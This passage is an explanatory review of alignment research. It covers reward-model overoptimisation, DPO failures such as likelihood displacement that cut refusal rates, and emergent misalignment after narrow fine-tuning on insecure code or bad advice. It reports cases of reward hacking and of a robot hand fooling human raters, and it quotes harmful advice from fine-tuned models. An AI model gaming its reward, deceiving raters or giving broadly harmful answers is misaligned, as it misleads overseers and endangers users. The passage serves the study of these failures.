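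The theory gives an upper bound on the gain but doesn't predict how steeply the reward falls beyond the best point. Aouad and colleagues selected or reweighted answers from a fixed language model rather than training one against their reward models, so the result still needs testing with policy training and with human preferences.

### A falling loss and a less likely answer

Many developers skip the separate reward model. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) introduced a method, usually called DPO, that trains the language model on the comparisons directly with a simple cross-entropy loss. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) sets out the derivation. For any reward r, the model that maximises the RLHF objective is

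π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x),

where Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to one. Solving for the reward gives

r(x, y) = β ln(π*(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) + β ln Z(x).

The last term is the same for both answers to a prompt, so it cancels when we subtract one reward from the other. Putting the difference into the Bradley–Terry formula gives the loss

−ln σ(β(Δ₁ − Δ₂)),

where Δ₁ is the change in the log-probability of the preferred answer since the reference model, and Δ₂ is the same change for the rejected answer.

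The loss depends only on the difference between the two changes. With β = 0.1, all of these are possible:

| Change for the preferred answer | Change for the rejected answer | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (start of training) | 0 | 0.693 |
| +2 | −8 | 0.313 |
| −2 | −12 | 0.313 |
| −20 | −30 | 0.313 |

In the third row, the preferred answer has become about seven times less likely, although the loss has more than halved. In the last row, the model has practically stopped giving it. The lost probability must go to other answers, but the loss doesn't depend on which ones. The training objective is therefore underspecified in a way that the loss curve can't show.

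*Unintentional Unalignment* (Razin, Malladi and colleagues, 2024) shows that this happens in practice. It defines likelihood displacement as a fall in the average log-probability of the preferred answers while the loss goes down. The displacement is benign if the probability moves to answers that are just as good, such as from "Yes" to "yes", and catastrophic if it moves to much worse ones. When Razin and colleagues trained OLMo-1B on a single prompt to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to a low of 0.01, averaged over ten runs, and "Yes" was among the words that gained most.

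Their explanation starts with how a language model represents each word, which is as a list of numbers. One DPO step changes a word's raw score in proportion to how well its list lines up with the list for the preferred word minus the list for the rejected word. Suppose "No" is preferred to "Never", and each list is a single number measuring agreement, with "Yes" at 1, "No" at −1 and "Never" at −1.5. "No" minus "Never" is then +0.5, so a step of size 1 raises the score of "Yes" by 0.5 and lowers "No" by 0.5 and "Never" by 0.75. If the model started with probabilities of 85% for "No", 5% for "Never" and 10% for "Yes", it now has about 73%, 3% and 23%. "No" has become more likely relative to "Never", as the loss requires, but only "Yes" has increased in probability.

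The same thing can happen with safety training. Razin, Malladi and colleagues tried to make two models, which already refused most unsafe requests, refuse more of them. Each model wrote two answers to every request, and an automatic judge marked refusals as better. For more than 70% of the requests, both answers were refusals, so training mostly taught the models to prefer one refusal to another. As the loss fell, the share of training requests refused dropped from 74.4% to 33.4% for Llama-3-8B-Instruct and from 80.5% to 54.8% for Gemma-2B-IT. Refusals of new requests fell by similar amounts, so the drop wasn't a failure to generalise.

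Neither slow convergence nor a bad local minimum caused the problem. Better data helped, whereas a better optimiser would not obviously have done so. The researchers measured how similar the model's internal representations of the two answers in each pair were, and kept only the 5% of pairs where they were least similar. Training on those pairs raised the refusal rates. Adding ordinary training on the preferred answers also prevented the drop but helped less. They point out that DPO often improves general instruction following, so displacement is probably harmless in many uses.

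### When the ranking doesn't change

DPO can also reduce its loss without correcting the mistakes it was meant to correct. Chen, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings*, measured ranking accuracy, the share of pairs in which the language model gives the preferred answer at least as high a probability as the rejected one. This differs from a reward model's accuracy because it uses the finished model's own probabilities of producing the two answers. Most of the preference-trained models they examined, including some trained by RLHF, scored below 60% on common datasets.

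They also calculated how well a perfect optimiser would do if it knew how many people prefer each answer. Zephyr-7B-DPO ranked 54% of pairs correctly on one dataset, after an adjustment for length, compared with 98% for the perfect optimiser at a typical value of β. Part of this gap comes from the data, which usually record one person's choice for each pair, so not all of it is optimisation error.

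A short theorem explains why the mistakes persist. If the reference model's log-probability for the rejected answer is c higher than for the preferred one, the trained model ranks them correctly only when the loss on that pair is at most −ln σ(βc). With β = 0.1 and c = 20, the loss must fall to 0.127. At 0.313, the value in the earlier table, the model would still give the rejected answer e¹⁰ (about 22,000) times the probability of the preferred one. A gap of 20 isn't extreme for long answers, whose log-probabilities add up over hundreds of tokens.

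In a test with Pythia-2.8B, the model with the lowest validation loss correctly ranked fewer than 10% of the pairs that the reference model had ranked wrongly. The loss had fallen mainly because the model became more confident about pairs it already ranked correctly. Chen and colleagues ran the full test on three model families but only one dataset.

More optimisation may not improve DPO's answers. Chen and colleagues stress that ranking accuracy isn't a measure of quality, and they found that raising it can make the answers worse. They compared it with win rate, which is how often a judge (here GPT-4) prefers the model's answer to a baseline. Near the reference model, ranking accuracy and win rate rose together. Farther away, win rate fell while ranking accuracy and the loss on held-out comparisons kept improving. A developer who chose the version with the lowest held-out loss would therefore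 have missed the version with the highest win rate.

This decline resembles overoptimisation. *Direct Preference Optimization* had already raised the question of whether a slight drop in its own results was due to overoptimisation. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that Gao and colleagues' curve for reinforcement learning also fits DPO and similar methods when GPT-4's judgements replace the gold reward. Correcting for answer length didn't remove the decline. According to the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), the pattern is consistent across RLHF, DPO and best-of-n selection, and can appear during the first pass through the training data.

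### When slow optimisation protects a model

In the invented best-of-n example, the gold reward is 0.8 at both distances, d = 1 and d = 4. A faster optimiser would help at d = 1 but do damage at d = 4. The reward model's score is higher at d = 4, so a developer who watches only that score would think the model there was much better.

Slow progress is harmful when the reward model ranks the language model's current answers accurately and the language model is still close to where it started. Low reward variance typically causes this delay, which leaves people with a worse model than their comparisons could have produced. Slow progress limits the damage when the reward model ranks those answers badly, or when the language model has already learned what it can from the comparisons. RM-Gemma-2B would probably have done less harm with lower variance, because its high variance made the language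 models learn its mistakes faster.

To find out which case applies, developers can ask people to compare fresh answers from the current model and check whether the reward model's scores match their choices. An old test set isn't enough. The reward model trained only on the dataset's answers was 76% accurate on that dataset but only 59% on the language model's own answers. Razin and colleagues found that reward models of this kind worked poorly for training and tended to cause reward hacking.

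Fresh comparisons also make further optimisation safer. Gao and colleagues calculated that retraining the reward model k times along the way would raise the final gold reward by γd ln k, assuming the constants stay the same from round to round. Going from one round to four would add about 1.4γd. This is an extrapolation from their curve, not an experimental result.

However, new comparisons by the same people can't correct errors in their judgement. Gao and colleagues describe a robotic hand, trained on human feedback, that learned to look as if it were grasping a ball. In their experiments, a gold model defines the right answer, so the measured curves leave out this kind of error. Where raters can be fooled, a model's answers may start to move away from what people want with less optimisation than such experiments would predict.

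## Do loss and local minima predict when narrow fine-tuning makes a model broadly harmful?

A language model can become harmful while its training loss falls as intended, even with no reward model to exploit. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o and several other models on programming tasks whose answers contained unrequested security flaws. The models learned to write insecure code, but they also began to give harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming. Some answers told users to electrocute themselves or suggested violence as a way to make money quickly, according to *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026). Researchers use the term "emergent misalignment" for broadly harmful behaviour that appears after fine-tuning on harmful examples from one narrow domain.

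The rate of harmful answers depended heavily on the questions. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) note in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* that the rate was 20% on eight questions that Betley and colleagues chose after seeing which answers were interesting, but 6% on 48 questions they had fixed in advance.

Betley and colleagues also trained two kinds of control model, one on secure code and the other on insecure code that the user had requested for an educational purpose. According to *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025), neither became broadly harmful. The educational control learned from the same flawed code as the model that did become harmful. A model can presumably reach a low loss on that code with either kind of request, so you couldn't tell from a low loss alone which model had become harmful.

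Suppose a security company wants a model that writes flawed code for testing its tools but otherwise behaves normally. Every training example is a programming task, so a model that is harmful only in its code can have the same loss as one that is harmful everywhere. Described this way, the problem is underspecification, but the loss, or the minimum that training settles in, may still help predict which of the two models the company will get.

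### Loss and harm in the same runs

Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) tested this directly in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* They fine-tuned three open models (Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct and Phi-4) with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes the original weights and trains a small number of added ones. Their training sets included insecure code, risky financial advice, bad medical advice and bad car maintenance advice.

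They also collected two sets of chemistry answers written by people on a question-and-answer site, one with the most upvoted answer to each question and the other with the most downvoted. Training on either set made models more harmful, but the downvoted answers had a larger effect. Part of the effect may therefore come from weakening earlier safety training, which can happen even when the new examples are good.

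The researchers tested the models on three sets of questions: eight from Betley and colleagues, each in three formats; 320 from a harmfulness benchmark; and 1,414 ordinary questions of the kind people ask chatbots. Each model answered every question 50 or 100 times. Other language models graded the answers from 0 to 100 for harmlessness and for alignment with human values, with higher scores being better.

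In most settings, harm rose roughly logarithmically as the loss on the narrow data fell. If L is the loss, the harmlessness score is approximately

a + b ln L,

where a and b are constants and b is positive. Each halving of the loss then costs about 0.69b points of harmlessness, whether the loss falls from 2 to 1 or from 0.2 to 0.1. The fit was not perfect. Scores fluctuated around the trend, and in some settings, such as Phi-4 on financial advice, the loss dropped quickly and then levelled off.

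### The search for a better minimum

If training can settle in several minima, some might fit the narrow data as well as the others without making the model broadly harmful. Zhang and colleagues looked for such minima by training Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on the same risky financial advice with different learning rate schedules.

Some runs lowered the learning rate smoothly along a cosine curve, with or without sudden returns to a high rate. Others raised and lowered it in cycles. Temporarily raising the learning rate can move the parameters from one low region of the loss surface to another.

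The researchers then looked for pairs of runs in which one had both a lower loss and a better score than the other, and measured the largest gap in score among these pairs. For example, if a run with a loss of 0.9 scored 70 and a run with a loss of 1.0 scored 50, the gap would be 20 points. A large gap that remained after testing on more questions would suggest that the better run had reached a different kind of solution.

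| Questions in the sample | Largest gap in harmlessness, ordinary questions | Largest gap in harmlessness, harmfulness benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| 24 | 18.8 | 15.7 |
| 50 | 10.2 | 9.6 |
| 100 | 8.7 | 4.9 |
| 200 | 4.1 | not tested |
| 320 | not tested | 2.1 |

The gaps shrank as the sample grew, so Zhang and colleagues concluded that they had found no meaningful alternative minimum. On Betley and colleagues' questions alone, the largest gap was 17 points, which could easily have been mistaken for a real finding. The largest gap among many pairs partly reflects luck, because it comes from whichever comparison the choice of questions favoured most.

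If the gap came from luck alone, it would shrink with the square root of the number of questions, so going from 24 to 320 questions should reduce it about 3.7-fold. On the harmfulness benchmark, it fell 7.3-fold. We would expect this faster fall if lower loss really does bring more harm, because a lower-loss run would then score better only if luck outweighed a real disadvantage. On the full benchmark, runs with higher loss tended to be more harmless (correlation 0.75). The average score was only 22 out of 100, so a better minimum could have scored much higher.

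This is still a small test. Zhang and colleagues presented it at a workshop, used only LoRA, and varied the schedule for only one model and one data set. All the schedules also began from the same fine-tuned assistant. The loss curves of the cyclic runs were nearly identical when they shared a learning rate, and the curves of the cosine runs eventually came together. The schedules may therefore have been too gentle to separate the runs. Zhang and colleagues allow that the runs may all have reached the same minimum, or that they reached different minima with the same fault. (The image classifiers that first memorised random labels show how much more drastic an intervention can be.)

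For at least some tasks, there does seem to be a narrow solution, in which a model learns the harmful task without becoming harmful in general. *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues, 2026) reports that Soligo and colleagues found one by adding a penalty on the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the original model. According to Zhang and colleagues, Soligo and colleagues' work also showed that the general solution was much easier to reach than the narrow one, by measures of efficiency and stability.

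Ordinary fine-tuning therefore seems to reach the general solution because of its inductive bias, not because it gets stuck in a bad local minimum. But the penalty is only a partial remedy. Kaczér and colleagues compared several such methods and found none that prevented the broad harm while fully preserving the narrow behaviour.

### Why a lower loss means more harm here

Developers usually treat a low loss as a success because they train on examples they want the model to imitate. When the examples are harmful, a lower loss means the model has learned more of the harmful behaviour. This change may or may not carry over to other topics.

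A simple model with invented numbers shows how this could produce the pattern that Zhang and colleagues observed. Let w measure how far training has pushed the model towards harmful answers, and let c be the share of this push that carries over to unrelated questions. The log-odds of a harmful answer (the logarithm of its probability divided by the probability of a harmless one) are

−4 + w on financial questions, and −4 + cw on unrelated ones.

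The training loss is minus the logarithm of the probability of a harmful answer on financial questions.

| Push w | Harmful answers on financial questions | Training loss | Harmful answers elsewhere, c = 0.25 | Harmful answers elsewhere, c = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2% | 4.02 | 2% | 2% |
| 4 | 50% | 0.693 | 5% | 12% |
| 6 | 88% | 0.127 | 8% | 27% |
| 8 | 98% | 0.018 | 12% | 50% |
| 10 | 99.8% | 0.002 | 18% | 73% |

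When the loss L is small, it is close to e^(4 − w), so w is about 4 − ln L. The log-odds of harm elsewhere are then about −4 + c(4 − ln L), which rise by 0.69c each time the loss halves. This explanation is rough because the real loss averages over many words unrelated to harm. Still, it shows why the loss can predict harm well for one model and data set but poorly across data sets, where c may differ.

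Zhang and colleagues found signs of this carry-over inside the models. They recorded activations, the numbers a network computes internally as it processes text, for training and evaluation questions before and after fine-tuning. They reconstructed the changes on evaluation questions fairly accurately from the 128 main directions of change on training questions. The cosine similarity between the reconstructed and actual changes was about 0.7 to 0.9, where 1 is a perfect match in direction.

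The changes also matched better for evaluation questions whose activations had overlapped more with those of the training questions before fine-tuning. In a middle layer, this overlap explained on average 84% of the variation in the match, compared with 3% for overlap with random directions. In the last layer, overlap with the training questions explained only 26%.

### Harm that comes after the task is learned

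Schreiber and Goldstein's conclusion seems to conflict with this. They repeated the insecure-code experiment on GPT-4o and 12 open models, with two random seeds for each open model. They measured how much worse each model became than a copy trained on secure code, which separates emergent misalignment from the general damage fine-tuning can do. GPT-4o showed the effect, but only two open models, DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B, showed it with both seeds, while three others showed it with only one seed.

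They also tested saved versions from throughout training. In each of the seven open-model runs that became misaligned, they looked for the last version that was not significantly more harmful than its secure-code counterpart. On average, these versions had learned 93% of the insecure-code task. One run of DeepSeek-V3.1 passed 93% by step 8 of 40. Across all the models, harm was almost uncorrelated with progress on the task, which suggests that developers could often stop early and keep most of the skill.

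These results conflict less with those of Zhang and colleagues than they first appear to. Schreiber and Goldstein compared harm with skill at the task, which can't exceed 100%, but the loss can keep falling after skill levels off. In the invented example with c = 0.5, increasing w from 6 to 10 raises the rate of harmful answers only from 88% to 99.8% on financial questions, but from 27% to 73% on other questions. Some harm may also have been present earlier without reaching statistical significance.

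Early stopping worked much less well with reckless medical advice. All 12 open models became misaligned, on average after learning 39% of the task. No run could be stopped before it became misaligned and still keep 90% of the task. Schreiber and Goldstein point out that medical advice overlaps with their test questions about safety, while insecure code is further from them. In the invented example, medical advice has a larger c.

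The researchers couldn't inspect saved versions of GPT-4o, so they reduced the learning rate to 3% of its default. The model kept 97.7% of its task performance and lost 76.5% of its misalignment. Slower training left this model closer to what people want, which can also happen when a reward is flawed.

Other experiments give mixed support to the idea that harm comes from training too long. *BLOCK-EM* (2026) restrained some of a model's internal features to prevent emergent misalignment. This worked for one pass through the data, but the misalignment eventually returned with further training. But more training on harmful data doesn't always make a model more harmful. Paulo and colleagues found that a random 5% of a set of bad career advice, about 300 examples, produced slightly more misalignment than the full set.

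Models also differ greatly in how they respond to the same data. Domingues and colleagues fine-tuned eight open models on each of 13 data sets and tracked eight kinds of harmful behaviour. The average change, as a share of the largest possible increase, was 0.565 for Ministral-3-14B and 0.001 for Qwen3.8-27B. Training had converged for the Qwen model too, so convergence on harmful data was not enough to make it harmful. Domingues and colleagues suggest that its unusual architecture may have limited what LoRA could change, because the added weights reached the attention mechanism in only 16 of its 64 layers.

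Domingues and colleagues found no clear relationship between model size and harm, whereas Schreiber and Goldstein found a correlation of 0.67. Both findings may be right, because the largest model in the first study had 70 billion parameters, and the open models that Schreiber and Goldstein found to be consistently affected had more than 200 billion.

A single rate of harmful answers can also hide what has changed. Averaged over the eight models, fine-tuning on insecure code produced a rate of 0.00 on Betley and colleagues' eight questions but increased discriminatory answers by 0.18 on the scale from 0 to 1. Among 1,317 pairs of fine-tuned models with identical rates on those questions, Domingues and colleagues found that 68% differed by more than 0.20 in at least one kind of harmful behaviour. The loss may therefore predict how much harm to expect but not what kind. However, Domingues and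 colleagues trained each combination only once, so some of the differences could be due to the random seed.

### Predictions from activations

The loss is a single number for a whole run, so it can't show which questions will lead to harmful answers. One model that Zhang and colleagues trained on insecure code scored about 74 for harmlessness on one question and nearly 100 on several others. To explain such differences, they recorded the activations that each question produced before fine-tuning and measured how strongly these pointed along 150 random directions. They fitted a regression that predicted the scores after fine-tuning from these measurements.

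On questions it wasn't fitted to, the regression explained about 20–50% of the variance in harmlessness. For ordinary questions after training on financial advice, its typical error was about 20 points, compared with 26.5 for always predicting the average. Activations from the pre-trained model, before instruction training, worked about as well as those from the finished assistant. But fitting the regression required the fine-tuned model's scores on other questions, so a developer could not have used it to predict harm before fine-tuning.

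Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*. They averaged the activations that the training questions produced in the original model, then measured how far each of 822 test questions was from this average. Across 12 combinations of model and data set, fine-tuned models gave more harmful answers to questions closer to the training data, with an average rank correlation of −0.73. The original models showed almost no such pattern.

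This figure makes individual predictions look easier than they are, because Li and colleagues averaged the scores of up to 20 questions at a time and reported the layer with the strongest correlation. Distance also failed to predict the effect of adding a few random tokens to a question, which hardly changes its meaning but could make the answer much more or less harmful. A direction fitted to the fine-tuned model's scores predicted these changes better.

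The format of the data also mattered. Li and colleagues rewrote the same content as code or ordinary advice, and the code versions produced about half as much misalignment on average. This fits their account, because a user's question looks more like a request for advice than a programming task. The contrast Schreiber and Goldstein found between medical advice and code could be partly due to format.

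### Predictions from the training data

In *Alignment Forecasting*, Chen, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested whether the risk can be predicted before training. They used more than 5,000 questions about whether a given data set would make a given model worse in a specific way, such as more deceptive or sycophantic. The questions covered 17 models and 32 data sets. They held back the five most capable models and some of the data sets for the final evaluation.

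Frontier models did poorly when simply asked for a forecast. On a balanced set of cases, where guessing would be right 50% of the time, GPT-5.6 Sol was right 48.8% of the time and Claude Fable 5 was right 51.0%. A more structured method did better. A language model read the data and rated how strongly and how broadly it encouraged bad behaviour. A simple regression combined these ratings with how often the same failure had appeared in other runs and how often the target model already behaved that way.

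Given one case where the failure appeared and one where it did not, this method gave the first a higher probability about 80% of the time. It used neither the training loss nor any other information from the run it was forecasting. The rating of how broadly the data encouraged bad behaviour contributed most, and differences between data sets mattered more than differences between models. However, Chen, Lee and colleagues measured behaviour with multiple-choice questions. Filtering real training data with the method usually improved the multiple-choice results but had no clear benefit in open-ended conversations.

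Some training examples do more damage than others. Paulo and colleagues estimated each example's influence on harmful behaviour by comparing the changes it would make to the model with the changes that would make harmful answers more likely. Training on the full set of bad career advice gave a misalignment rate of about 45%. Removing the most influential fifth reduced the rate to about 40%, while removing the least influential fifth raised it to almost 55%. An example's loss was a poor guide to its influence. This method requires a model that has already become misaligned, so it is more useful for repairing a data set than for predicting misalignment before training.

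Some other plausible warning signs have also predicted misalignment poorly. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) tracked the size of the gradients and the similarity of the LoRA weights during training, and neither reliably indicated when a model was becoming misaligned. Good behaviour before fine-tuning also offers little protection. In *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), models that had been much less misaligned before narrow fine-tuning still became misaligned on all three harmful data sets. Schreiber and Goldstein found that models with better initial alignment tended to deteriorate more.

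Reading the training data can also fail to predict harm when a model learns from another model. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026) studied on-policy distillation, in which a student model writes answers and a teacher model guides how it changes them. A judge removed 15–20% of the students' answers, including the visibly misaligned ones, before they could affect training. After three passes through the data, the filtered and unfiltered Llama students had nearly identical misalignment rates of 39.6% and 39.3%, and two other models gave similar results. The harm presumably came through the teacher's guidance on answers that looked harmless, so a forecaster who read only those answers would probably not have predicted it.
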